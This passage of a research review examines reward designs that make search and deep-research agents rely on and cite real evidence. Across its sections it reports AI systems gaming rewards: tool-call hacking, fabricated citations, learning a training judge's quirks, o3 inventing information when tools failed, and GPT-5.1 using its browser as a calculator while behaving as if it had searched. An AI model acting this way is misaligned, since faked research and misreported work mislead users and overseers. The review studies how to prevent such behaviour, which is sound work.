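- **Think-search:** whether the agent's reasoning motivates the query that follows it.
- **Information-think:** whether the reasoning after a search makes proper use of the text that came back.
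- **Think-answer:** whether the last block of reasoning contains the final answer.

The paper's training method, VERITAS, adds these scores to the usual reward for an exact match. The team gave think-search a weight of zero, because existing agents already did well on it. The rest is a weighted sum:

reward = exact match + 0.05 × information-think + 0.02 × think-answer

The extra terms have small weights, so they mostly separate attempts that are equally correct. A right answer scores 1.07 with consistent reasoning and 1 with inconsistent reasoning, while a wrong answer with consistent reasoning scores 0.07. In the gated medical reward, by contrast, one unsupported claim cancels the credit for a right answer.

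A string match is enough to check the think-answer link, but the information-think link needs a language model as the judge. Calling a large commercial model for every step would have been too slow and expensive, so the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples and used 24,000 of them to train a smaller judge from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. On the remaining 3,000, the smaller judge's labels matched Claude's 89.9% of the time. A researcher also labelled 100 examples by hand, and those labels matched the smaller judge's on 91% and Claude's on 85%.

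The think-answer score also rose, from 0.808 to 0.870, when the reward included both terms. But the team used the same small judge to supply the reward and to evaluate the finished agents, so some of the gain in the information-think score could come from the agent learning what this judge accepts.

The timing of the extra rewards made a large difference. The version with these results was rewarded only for correct answers during the first epoch (one pass through the training questions), and the extra rewards were phased in over the next half epoch. Applying the information-think reward from the start raised the information-think score from 0.697 to 0.766 but lowered accuracy from 44.7% to 43.3%, close to the 43.1% of plain Search-R1. The team calls this reward hacking and argues that the early reward stopped the agent from exploring. Raising the weight of either extra reward above 0.05 also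 hurt performance.

However, delaying the reward removed almost all of the gain in the information-think score on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require the agent to combine facts from several articles. The score was 0.349 for plain Search-R1, 0.354 with the delayed reward and 0.595 with the early one. The team's own results show a trade-off between faithful reasoning and accuracy once the reward is strong enough to change behaviour on hard questions, although the team concludes that the two reinforce each other.

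VERITAS uses a judge to check whether an agent's reasoning is consistent with the text it has just retrieved. This check cannot show whether the agent learned a fact from the text or recalled it and then wrote reasoning that fits. VERITAS also doesn't cover citations, since these agents write short answers without them.

### Tool-call hacking and Proof-of-Use

An agent can also make searches that contribute nothing. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "tool-call hacking" for a policy that earns high rewards for well-formed tool calls and correct answers while its reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. The paper describes two symptoms: the agent keeps using one tool regardless of the question, or its reasoning stays the same when someone changes the content of the search results.

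After DeepResearcher, an agent rewarded only for format and correct answers, was retrained on a wider set of tools, web search made up 94.6% of its calls. The tool for opening and reading pages almost disappeared, at 3.2%. The variety of tools it used clearly collapsed, but this doesn't prove that the agent ignored its search results. An agent might rely heavily on the snippets that web search returns and get no benefit from opening the pages.

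The proposed remedy gives every returned snippet an identifier. Before reasoning further, the agent must label each set of results as helpful or not and list the identifiers of the snippets it used. Training then combines three scores.

A step receives a citation score of +1 if its markers are well formed, its identifiers exist, and its list of identifiers matches the verdict, with at least one for a "yes" and none for a "no". Any other step scores −1. This penalizes invented identifiers but doesn't measure whether the agent relied on the snippets.

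The perturbation score tests whether an agent relies on the sources it cites. The training program picks one step and changes the evidence behind it. If the agent said "yes" at that step, the program replaces the cited snippets with text on an unrelated topic. The reward is the resulting fall in the probability of "yes", so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.7. If the agent said "no", the program inserts an invented snippet that looks relevant and rewards a rise in the probability of "yes".

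The answer score mixes two grades from a judge, GPT-4o-mini:

answer score = α × support from cited evidence + (1 − α) × correctness

The weight α starts high and falls as the agent's accuracy improves. The total reward is the average of the three scores, or −1 if the trajectory has the wrong format.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way, after supervised training on trajectories generated by GPT-5. A judge rated 78.0% of its answers correct on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 67.4% for the retrained DeepResearcher. On HotpotQA the figures were 67.2% and 61.7%, and the new agent also scored higher on the other five question sets. When the team removed the support grade, training became unstable and often collapsed.

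These results measure accuracy. The paper gives one example that tests reliance, in which Ma and colleagues replaced a search result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and would now check something else, whereas the Proof-of-Use agent marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. They report seeing this contrast consistently but give no rate.

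The perturbation score is a causal test because it changes the evidence and observes the effect, but it tests the agent's verdict rather than its final answer. An agent could learn to recognize irrelevant snippets, change its verdict accordingly, and still write its answer from memory. The support grade is meant to detect this, but it measures agreement between the answer and the cited evidence, which post-rationalization would produce. It also counts for less as the agent becomes more accurate, which is when answering from memory is most likely to be rewarded.

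### Rewards based on removing the evidence

Two later methods test the response itself. In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) stop a trajectory just before its final answer, delete every retrieved passage, and have the model answer again with its reasoning left in place. If the answer changes, the original depended on the passages. Running this test on every training attempt would take too much compute, so they train a small classifier to predict its result from the model's internal activations. A second classifier predicts whether the model could have answered without searching.

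With d for the predicted dependence on evidence and b for the predicted ability to answer without it, both between 0 and 1, a correct answer earns:

- after searching: 1 + 0.6 × d × (1 − b), minus 0.02 if the agent searched more than once
- without searching: 1 + 0.5 × b

Suppose d is 0.9 after a single search. On a question the model can't answer alone (b = 0.2), searching earns a reward of 1.43, while a correct guess earns 1.10. On a question it knows well (b = 0.9), searching earns 1.05 and answering directly earns 1.45. The reward thus lets the model answer from memory when its memory is good, and encourages it to rely on sources only when it needs evidence.

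The classifiers go out of date as the model changes, so the team refits them about every 25 updates. By update 150, classifiers that had not been refitted predicted dependence on evidence only slightly better than chance.

The team took questions that each agent had answered correctly after searching, replaced the fact in the text that gave the answer, and measured how often the agent kept its original answer. Agents that did so less often relied more on the text.

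| Agent | NQ, 3B | NQ, 7B | 2Wiki, 3B | 2Wiki, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5 with search | 6.9% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| Search-R1 | 4.9% | 4.6% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Search-G1 | 3.4% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

Search-G1 kept the fewest answers, and it was more accurate than Search-R1 while using fewer searches. In a separate sample, human reviewers judged 84.2% of its correct answers to be supported. On 600 shared questions, 36.0% of its answers were both correct and supported, almost the same as the 35.5% from training with GPT-5 as the judge. Its main advantage over training with a judge is therefore lower cost.

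The first two rows suggest the opposite of the medical experiment, where outcome training made answers depend less on evidence. This version of Search-R1 also had a bonus for answering directly, and the table covers a different set of questions for each agent. The tests also differ, since Cheng and colleagues gave the agent text that contradicted its original answer, while Chen and colleagues gave it text on another subject. A model may readily adopt an answer it finds in a passage but still rely on memory when the passages contain no answer.

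Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, replace the changed-or-unchanged test with a graded one. Their reward needs training data that marks which documents support the answer. It compares how probable the model finds its own response with all the documents and with the most important supporting document removed:

contribution = log P(response | all documents) − log P(response | that document removed)

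reward = contribution ÷ √(length in tokens)

Contributions below a threshold receive no reward. If a 100-token response has a log-probability of −20 with the document and −50 without it, the contribution is 30 and the reward is 3. The team found that this reward alone could favour responses that repeat an error from a document. In the combined version, they rescale the reward to between 0 and 1 across the attempts at each question, and a wrong answer scores zero.

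The experiments used base versions of Qwen3 with 8 and 30 billion parameters, which received documents instead of searching for them. On PRGB, a benchmark that puts placeholders in the documents so that a model can't answer from memory, models trained with the new reward scored more than 3 points higher than models trained without it.

This measures causal reliance for the whole response, but it is biased towards copying. A document makes its own phrases more probable, so text that repeats them scores higher. Tan and colleagues show that document numbers and copied details receive the highest scores. Dividing by the square root of the length limits the gain from padding a response with quotations but does not remove it. Search-G1 avoids this problem because its measure depends only on whether a short answer changes. For the same reason, it would need reworking for a long report, where deleting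 the evidence might change some claims and leave others intact.

None of these methods rewards an agent for a link between a sentence and the passage cited beside it. Khan and Bhuyan propose using their own test for this during training. The test plants words from the agent's answer in an uncited passage and would deduct points if the citation moves to that passage. It requires no judge model, but they have not trained an agent with it. They always added the words at the end of a passage. Training would need to vary the position, because an agent could otherwise avoid the penalty by ignoring the last line of every passage.

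## Does post-training teach models to invent sources?

A research agent starts from a language model already trained to answer questions. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, which only continues the text it is given. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually by having it imitate example answers and then rewarding answers that people or programs prefer. If post-training encourages a model to invent sources, an agent may already have that habit when its search training begins.

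An invented reference looks as good as a real one to a grader who doesn't look it up, and looking up references is slow. Rewarding answers that appear well sourced could therefore favour invented references. Zain Naboulsi tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a pre-registered study that put its hypotheses and planned analyses on public record before testing any model.

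### Twelve checkpoints and 900 questions

The 900 questions cover US federal case law, science and medicine, with 300 in each field. In each field, a third of the questions are about well-known works that a capable model should recall. Another third are about real but obscure works, with 2 to 49 citations, that a model is unlikely to have memorized. The rest are about works that do not exist, so any source a model offers for them is invented.

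Naboulsi put the questions to twelve checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. They came from three open model families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family supplied a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), a version after preference optimization (training towards preferred answers) and the final release. None could search. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, which made 43,200 answers.

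A program looked up the 40,840 citations in scholarly and legal databases, and a language model with web search reviewed the ones it could not confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it cited at least one work that doesn't exist, so an answer without citations counted as clean. The "fabrication rate" for the medical agent MedAgent-R1 instead counted claims without a supporting citation.

On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with an invented source rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% at the final stage of post-training. It rose similarly steeply for the well-known and nonexistent works. Base models rarely cite anything, so they have few chances to invent a source, which explains part of the increase. OLMo 2's base model cited something in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the released version.

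Compared with the base models, the odds of an invented source were 10 times higher after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times higher after preference optimization, and they did not change detectably after that. Supervised fine-tuning involves no reward, so rewards could not have directly caused the largest jump. They might still have contributed indirectly if the example answers came from models that had themselves been trained with rewards.

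### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi had predicted a more specific pattern. If models invent sources only because they cannot recall real ones, they should behave much the same on obscure works and nonexistent ones, since they can't supply a correct reference for either. If training has rewarded answers that look sourced, the rise should be steepest on questions about obscure works, where a real source exists but is hard to recall.

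The odds of an invented source rose with each stage of post-training, but not clearly faster for obscure works than for well-known ones. The multiplier per stage was 1.09 times as large for obscure works, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.21. Naboulsi had registered 23 checkpoints but ran only 12, which made the test weaker than planned and left a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size.

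After finding the shortfall, Naboulsi added three registered checkpoints: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-72B. This raised the chance of detection to 83%. The ratio fell to 0.93 (interval 0.86 to 1.01), so if anything, the rise was slower on obscure questions.

The failed prediction does not rule out reward hacking. A reward for looking well sourced applies to every question, so it could produce a general habit of supplying references instead of a strategy for hard cases. Naboulsi mentions this reading but does not count the broad rise as evidence for it, because many other explanations would also predict a broad rise.

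### Asking for sources

The clearest result comes from changing the prompt while keeping the model the same. One version contained only the question, and another added a request for at least two academic citations.

| Models | Question only | Citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The figures are estimated shares of answers with an invented source. The two changes differ by 47.8 points overall and by more than 42 points in each of the three fields. The base models' rate fell because they mostly stopped citing when the prompt asked for citations, so we can infer little about their honesty from the drop.

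The added checkpoints complicated the comparison. Across fifteen checkpoints the gap was 41.5 points, and the post-trained models behaved almost exactly as before. But Qwen2.5-72B's base model moved in the opposite direction from the other three base models. Its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, and Naboulsi has no explanation. Only the rise among post-trained models holds up.

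A request for citations may also lead a model to write longer answers, which have more room for sources. Naboulsi therefore included a prompt that asked for at least three substantive paragraphs and mentioned neither citations nor sources. With that prompt, about 45% of the post-trained models' answers contained an invented source, 28.4 percentage points less than with the request for citations. The effect thus comes mainly from the request for citations.

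The size of that difference depends on how Naboulsi checked the citations. The registered procedure accepted any citation that the databases had matched. In a blind check of 20 such citations, 8 were invented, so Naboulsi had the reviewing model examine 6,852 more. It rejected 27%, and the corrected figures include those rejections. Under the registered procedure, the difference is 12.6 points instead of 28.4, and the 47.8-point gap shrinks to 33.5. The direction is the same under both procedures, but the true size is uncertain.

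Some of the effect is also arithmetic. An answer counts as fabricated if any of its citations is invented, so citing more raises the fabrication rate even if each citation is no more likely to be invented. If each citation had an independent 40% chance of being invented, 40% of answers with one citation would count as fabricated, compared with 64% of answers with two. In the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, holding the number of citations constant reduced the interaction from an odds ratio of 6.75 to 2.28 but did not eliminate it.

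The fourth prompt told the models that uncertainty was preferable to a wrong citation. Across all checkpoints, the share of answers that cited anything fell from 67.7% with the plain question to 31.9%, so the models could evidently leave out citations when the prompt made that acceptable. The effect was much larger in some models than in others.

### What a careless grader would prefer

A reward can teach models to invent sources only if the grader prefers answers that contain invented sources. To test whether a naive grader would, Naboulsi trained a small preference model on four surface features of each answer: the number of citations, how closely their format followed convention, how plausible the author names looked, and how plausible the venues looked. The model had no information about whether the sources existed. It was trained on 14,400 answers from the Tülu 3 models, half of them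 post-trained.

The preference model then compared 3,600 pairs of answers from OLMo 2, a model family it had not been trained on, with one answer in each pair from the base model and one from the released, post-trained model. It preferred the post-trained answer 86% of the time. The post-trained model also invented far more sources, so a grader of this kind would push training toward inventing more sources.

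Almost all of the preference came from the number of citations. Among pairs with the same number, the post-trained answer won only 52% of the time, and 856 of those 904 pairs were ties. This is evidence that a grader who counts citations would reward the post-trained models, but it doesn't show that convincing names and journal titles fool a grader. It also doesn't show that any developer used such a grader, because the preference model is a stand-in that Naboulsi built for the study.

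In a further experiment, a classifier that read the internal activations of Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model could tell the model's invented citations from its real ones with a score of 0.886, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance at this task. In principle, a training program could use the first classifier to flag suspect citations without looking them up. The result doesn't mean that the model deliberately invents sources, a reading Naboulsi rules out.

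### Reward hacking or following instructions?

Naboulsi's answer to whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". As the hypothesis predicts, post-trained models invent many more sources when asked for them, and a plausible careless grader would prefer their answers. But the study compares finished checkpoints, and no one varied the reward while holding the rest of training fixed.

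Models could produce the same results simply by following instructions, which post-training teaches them to do. A model that is asked for two citations, has no search tool and cannot recall a suitable paper can comply only by making something up, even if training never rewarded citing. The longer-answer prompt shows that length is not the main cause, but it cannot distinguish a learned preference for citations from general instruction-following, because a request for citations is itself an instruction. The large jump after supervised fine-tuning fits the instruction-following explanation well.

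If models invent sources because graders have rewarded citations without checking them, developers should check citations during grading. If models do it only because they are too obedient, developers need to train them to decline part of a request, and checking citations would help only if the grading also rewarded declining.

There are several reasons for caution about the numbers. Naboulsi, who works at Sparq and paid for the study personally, is its sole author and also labelled every citation in the human checks, so there is no measure of agreement between people. Of 60 citations that the reviewing model called invented, Naboulsi agreed on 48. The model's standards also shifted partway through the run, and the share of citations it called invented rose from 37% to 49% although the material had not changed. Naboulsi found no sign that this shift affected the comparison between training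 stages, and mixed evidence on whether it affected the comparison between prompts. The differences between groups are therefore more reliable than the absolute rates.

The biggest limit in applying these results to research agents is that the models answered from memory. An agent with a search tool can satisfy a request for sources by citing what it found. Naboulsi did not run the experiment with search, but points to an audit of commercial legal research tools that produced false information 17% to 33% of the time even though they could search a case database.

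### Rewarding references that exist

*Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student project at Stanford, did change the reward. Goyal trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,479 questions about COVID-19. The model wrote answers with numbered references from memory, and a program looked up each reference in two scholarly indexes, Crossref and OpenAlex. A reference counted as valid if the program found a close enough match on title, authors, year and journal.

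reward = (valid references − 2 × invalid references) ÷ all references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

For a question about irritable bowel syndrome, the untrained model's best answer had 2 valid references out of 8, and the trained model's had 5 out of 9. Each valid reference added 1 point, each invalid one subtracted 2, and the total was divided by the number of references. Leaving aside the small penalty for uncited sentences, the two answers score (2 − 12) ÷ 8 = −1.25 and (5 − 8) ÷ 9 = −0.33. An answer with no references scored −1, which is better than the untrained model's answer but worse than the trained model's.

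On 40 medical questions from a separate benchmark, with four answers to each, the share of references that failed the check fell from 85.5% to 76.7%. The number of valid references rose from 168 to 287, while the length of the reference lists barely changed. So the model did not improve its score by citing less, although the reward would have allowed it to. An answer scores above −1 only if more than a third of its references are valid, and the trained model averaged −1.31, so it would have scored better with no references. It may never have learned to omit them because it almost always wrote a reference list, and GRPO can reinforce only what appears in the model's attempts.

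The training also changed which works the model cited. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89 across the 160 answers. The share of references with a DOI, a permanent identifier that links to a paper, fell from 54% to 14%. Goyal interprets the drop as greater care, because an invented DOI often resolves to a different paper and fails the check. The drop also leaves readers with fewer DOIs to check.

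When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that topic, while the trained model cited better-known papers on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The trained model's references were real but irrelevant, and the reward did not measure relevance. A reward would have to check the content of the source to catch such references. Some rewards for reports do this by penalizing references that the retrieved evidence doesn't support.

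This is a course report with one training run per configuration and a single small test set. Goyal chose the best checkpoint, at step 750, using the same 40 questions used to report the result, which exaggerates the improvement. With further training, the failure rate rose back to 79.7%. As part of an audit for reward hacking, Goyal checked that answers with a positive score cite as many works as other answers, but only about 4 of the 160 answers had a positive score. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters did better without this training than the trained model, with 68.5% of its references failing.

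Goyal's project shows that a small model without search can invent references somewhat less often when it is rewarded for citing ones that exist. It does not show that an earlier reward caused the model to invent references. Testing that would require comparing two copies of one model, one rewarded for the number of citations and the other for citations that a lookup confirms are real, and Goyal trained only with the lookup.

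### Invented sources in systems that search

Commercial systems that can search also cite invented sources. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by ten systems had probably never existed. The combined rate was 10.7% for the two deep research agents and 4.8% for the eight models with simpler search.

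Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent accounts for that gap. OpenAI's agent invented addresses less often than most of the simpler systems, so long research does not by itself lead to invented addresses. The team classed a dead link as invented if the Internet Archive had no copy of the page, so the count includes some real pages that the archive missed. They compared finished products from different companies, so the figures cannot be traced to a training reward.

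Rao and colleagues also found a remedy that requires no training. They gave three models a tool that checks whether a link works and let them correct their answers, which brought dead links below 1% in all three. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

Developers have more direct knowledge of their rewards, and OpenAI has described cases where training encouraged models to misreport their research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), reinforcement learning can teach a model to trick fallible graders, because successful tricks earn a high reward. Earlier models had made up information when a search tool failed. OpenAI therefore gave GPT-5's reasoning model tasks it couldn't complete, some with disabled tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them.

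In a test with broken browsing tools, OpenAI classed 11% of the new model's responses as deceptive, compared with 61% for its predecessor, o3. The two models differ in many ways besides this reward, so the reward may not explain the whole drop. The test also closely resembles the training tasks, so the gain may be smaller in unfamiliar situations. It covers made-up information in general, not just invented sources.

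In a later case, OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They traced this to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which the company had found in GPT-5.1, among the deceptive behaviours it checks for before release. GPT-5.1 did not invent a source in this case, but the faulty reward taught a widely used system to imitate research.

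## What does a rubric-graded report reward pay for?

Outcome rewards don't suit long reports, because two good reports on the same question may not share a sentence. For example, two good reports on whether to replace a gas boiler with a heat pump in a 1930s house can cover different costs and even reach different recommendations.

Agents trained on short answers also do badly at reports. *DR Tulu* tested the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 on four report benchmarks. It averaged 14.9 out of 100, while Qwen3-8B with search and no further training averaged 31.9. Search-R1 started from an older model and writes no citations, so its training explains only part of the gap.

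### One rubric, two reports

The *DR Tulu* team computes the rubric score of a report as follows:

score = sum of (weight × judgment) ÷ sum of the positive weights

The judgment for each item is 0, 0.5 or 1. An item with a negative weight describes a flaw. The invented rubric below is for the heat pump question and includes judgments for two reports.

| Item | Weight | Sourced report | Report from memory |
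|---|---|---|---|
| Compares yearly running costs, with figures | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives a typical installation cost for a house of this age | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains how insulation affects a heat pump | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| States that heat pumps work below freezing, but less efficiently | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends a system without giving reasons | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The first agent took every figure from pages it had read, while the second wrote the same sentences without opening a page. Both score 12.5 ÷ 14 = 0.89, because the judge receives the same sentences and no rubric item covers sources. GRPO then reinforces both attempts equally.

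The sourced report scores higher if the agent writing from memory gets a fact wrong and the rubric includes the correct one. Suppose the second rubric item gave the true range of installation costs and the report from memory gave a figure outside it. That report's score would drop to 8.5 ÷ 14 = 0.61. A rubric can therefore reward accuracy on the facts it includes.

Adding an item such as "gives a source for each cost" helps less than it seems to. A judge that sees only the report can check that a reference is present but not that it supports the figure, so the second agent could get credit by attaching a plausible one.

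The rubric can also score an honest report below one that overstates its evidence. Suppose the first agent found prices only for modern houses and wrote that it had no reliable figure for a 1930s house. The judge might give 0.5 on the second item, which would lower the score to 10.5 ÷ 14 = 0.75. The report written from memory would still score 0.89, although nobody checked its figure.

Real systems can also tie on a rubric while citing very differently. AstaBench-ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of 100 questions about scientific literature, scores rubric coverage separately from citations. The *DR Tulu* team published these results:

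| System | Rubric coverage | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 91.6 | 47.3 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5 with search | 92.3 | 67.8 | 45.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 91.5 | 77.4 | 43.1 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 92.4 | 90.5 | 71.6 |

The four systems differ by less than one point in coverage but by 43 points in citation precision. Some of them cite only web addresses, so the judge had to work from the text of whole pages, which may have affected their figures. The table compares finished systems and can't show what their training rewarded, but a reward based on coverage alone would have scored all four about the same.

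### DR Tulu's changing checklist

*DR Tulu* is an 8-billion-parameter agent trained from Qwen3-8B. It first learned to imitate about 16,000 example trajectories, most written by GPT-5. It then trained with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 open-ended questions, using GRPO to compare eight attempts at each.

Language models write the rubrics in two stages. Before training, a program searches the web or scientific papers for each question, and a model uses the results to write checklist items that stay in use throughout training. During training, GPT-4.1 receives the question, the existing items and all eight attempts, including the text their searches returned, and adds at most five new items. Positive items reward strengths or facts missing from the existing list, and negative items penalize faults in the attempts.

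The program then removes any new item on which all eight attempts received the same judgment, since GRPO learns only from differences between scores. It keeps at most five of the rest, choosing those that best separate the attempts. This limits what the method can correct, because if all eight attempts overstate their evidence in the same way, the program would remove an item against overstatement until at least one attempt avoids the fault.

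Searching before writing a rubric makes its items more specific. By the team's count, 56% of the initial items and 52% of the later ones state a checkable fact, compared with 22% of items a model wrote without searching. In a short comparison over 500 training steps, rubrics based on search raised the average over four benchmarks from 54.7 to 56.7. Rubrics written without search reached 55.6, and one general rubric for all questions reached 54.8.

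That general rubric asked for "minimal factual errors", but its judge received no evidence to check facts against. The judge in the main training run, GPT-4.1-mini, doesn't receive the pages the agent read either. It receives the question, the final report and one checklist item, and its instructions are to ignore every other quality of the report. Evidence affects the rubric score only through the wording of the checklist items, so a report earns credit for stating a fact whether the agent found it or remembered it.

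Some rubric items can discourage overstatement. The instructions to GPT-4.1 include an example of a negative item about confusing correlation with causation. A judge can often spot that error from the report alone, but would need the source to notice that a report had turned a suspected cause into a confirmed one. The prompt for GPT-5's example trajectories asked for reports that admit thin or conflicting evidence, so the agent could learn caution by imitation, but the rubric reward had no dedicated term to preserve it.

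### What DR Tulu pays for citations

The team added a separate citation reward, which does use the retrieved text:

citation reward = 0.6 × claim score + 0.4 × share of valid identifiers

An identifier is valid if it matches a snippet the agent retrieved, so this part checks that the source exists and that the agent received it. For the claim score, a judge splits the report into claims and rates each cited claim twice. Support earns 1, 0.5 or 0, and relevance earns 1 or 0. The claim's score is the F1 combination of the two:

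2 × support × relevance ÷ (support + relevance)

An uncited claim scores 0 if it needs a citation and 1 if it does not.

Suppose the sourced heat pump report makes ten claims that need a source. Eight have full support and score 1 each, one has partial support from a relevant snippet and scores 0.67, and one has no citation and scores 0. The average is 0.87. If all the report's identifiers are valid, it earns 0.6 × 0.87 + 0.4 = 0.92. The report from memory has no citations and earns 0, so the two reports no longer tie. If the report from memory cited retrieved snippets that were all irrelevant, it would still earn 0.4 for valid identifiers.

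Two smaller rewards cover behaviour that merely accompanies research. One increases with each of the first three searches, whether or not the agent uses the results. The other gives credit for correct formatting, at least one citation and at least one query.

DR Tulu's citations improved a great deal during training:

| Version of the 8B model | Rubric coverage | Answer precision | Citation precision | Citation recall |
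|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search | 42.8 | 92.1 | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| After supervised training | 81.4 | 91.0 | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 92.4 | 98.8 | 90.5 | 71.6 |

These scores are from the same literature benchmark, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, so the gains don't depend on the model that graded the agent during training. Each version's overall score is the average of the four columns. Reinforcement learning raised the overall score from 72.3 to 88.3, and citations account for about 70% of that rise.

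It is harder to determine which reward improved the citations. The team used the citation reward for the first 650 training steps, then switched it off because the reward had stopped rising and its many judge calls slowed training. They switched it back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. The figures in the table were measured after step 4,000, and the team does not report how large the drop was.

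This suggests that a rubric reward alone may not preserve good citations, but the evidence comes from a single run with other disruptions, including periods when the search service returned only errors. The decline also seems to have been slow. In the comparison described earlier, the team continued training from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without the citation reward, and the two versions scored 86.4 and 86.7 respectively on the literature benchmark. Citations make up half of that score, so a large early drop in their quality would probably have shown in the results.

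The team concluded from that comparison that the rubric reward drives most of the agent's gains. That is reasonable for the overall scores, but the test started after the agent had trained with the citation reward for 650 steps. A run without the citation reward from the beginning would show how much the rubric reward affects citations.

### Step-DeepResearch removes partial credit

The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese AI company StepFun, describes a larger agent, trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Base with a rubric-based reward. A language model writes the rubric before the question. It produces a summary of a hidden task and weighted checklist items, then writes a user's question to fit them. It labels each item as an explicit requirement, an implicit requirement or a flaw, and StepFun discards the example if any label changes once the question exists. Another model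 checks that the question and the items agree.

Writing the items first helps the rubric cover things a user would want but might not think to request. But StepFun describes no search at this stage, so the facts in the items depend on the writing model's existing knowledge.

Asking a large model to judge dozens of items for every report would cost too much, so StepFun trained a smaller judge on scores and explanations from a stronger model. Each training example contains a question, its rubric and a report, but not the retrieved sources, which are not given to DR Tulu's rubric judge either.

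The judge first marks each item as fully satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. StepFun found that strong models agreed less with each other, and with human experts, on the middle category, so it converts the three verdicts to two. A partly satisfied requirement gets no credit, and a partly present flaw counts in full.

Under this rule, the two identical heat pump reports still tie, now at 11 ÷ 14 = 0.79, because both lose their half credit for insulation. The honest report that lacked a reliable installation cost also loses all credit for that item and scores 7 ÷ 14 = 0.50, so its gap to the report from memory doubles from 0.14 to 0.29. If the rubric had an item against unsupported figures and the judge had the sources, the strict rule would instead penalize the report from memory more heavily. The rule's effect on honesty therefore depends on which items the rubric contains.

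During supervised training, StepFun taught the agent to cite by including citation markers in the example reports. It describes no separate citation term in the reinforcement learning reward, but plans to add measures such as factual consistency and traceable citations to its training objectives. It acknowledges that the agent can still produce "plausible but unprovable" inferences.

The finished agent scored 57.0 for citation quality on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark with checklists written by experts, and tied with Gemini Deep Research for the top score. StepFun does not report a citation-quality score for the model before reinforcement learning. In its only comparison between versions, StepFun removed an earlier training stage and asked people which reports they preferred, so the effect of the rubric reward on citations is unknown.

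### Rubrics learned from readers' preferences

If language models write rubrics badly, people could teach them what a good report looks like. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 pairs of reports. At least three experts compared each pair, and the majority decided which report was better. The team then trained Qwen3 models with 14 and 30 billion parameters to write a weighted rubric for any question.

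A rubric gets +1 if it gives the preferred report a higher score than the rejected one, and −1 otherwise. It loses a further point if a program can't parse it. A second judge adds credit for a rubric that is coherent, relevant and broad in coverage. In testing, the larger model's rubrics scored the preferred report higher 65.7% of the time, compared with 60.8% for GPT-5's rubrics and 48.8%, no better than chance, for a general rubric written by people.

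Pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit. The true limit is probably higher, because the test labels are majority votes and an expert should agree with the majority more often than with another expert.

The team also used the rubrics as rewards to train Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent with 30 billion parameters, inside a workflow that separates planning, searching and writing. Its score on DeepResearch Bench rose from 41.8 to 49.3, compared with 43.4 when the rewards came from GPT-5's rubrics.

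None of this required better sourcing. The experts judged usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit to the question, and a filter had already removed reports with evident factual errors or disorganized citations. That filtering makes sense for teaching fine distinctions, but it leaves few pairs in which one report is well sourced and the other isn't. A rubric item about sources would earn credit only if it helped predict the experts' choices, which it rarely could when both reports were similarly sourced.

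Preferences also reflect what readers have time to check. StepFun found that checking every claim in a long report took too much work, so its human evaluators checked only key conclusions and figures. Learning from preferences could make a rubric match readers' impressions more closely but still not penalize unsupported citations.

Lv and colleagues report four DeepResearch Bench measures: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability. Gains on these measures don't show whether citations got better or worse, and the team lists factuality among the qualities that are still hard to assess.

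### Reward hacking, observed and feared

All three teams warn of more reward hacking than they observed, and the cases they did observe mostly concern style. In one small experiment, the *DR Tulu* team trained Qwen3-8B repeatedly on a single request for a survey paper. Some attempts contained unrequested Python code. A fixed rubric did not mention the code, but a changing rubric added a penalty for it, and the code became less common.

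In the same team's experiments, a version that skipped supervised training earned the highest reward during reinforcement learning but did much worse on the benchmarks. The team suspects that this version learned the quirks of the training judge, though differences between the training and benchmark rubrics could also explain the result.

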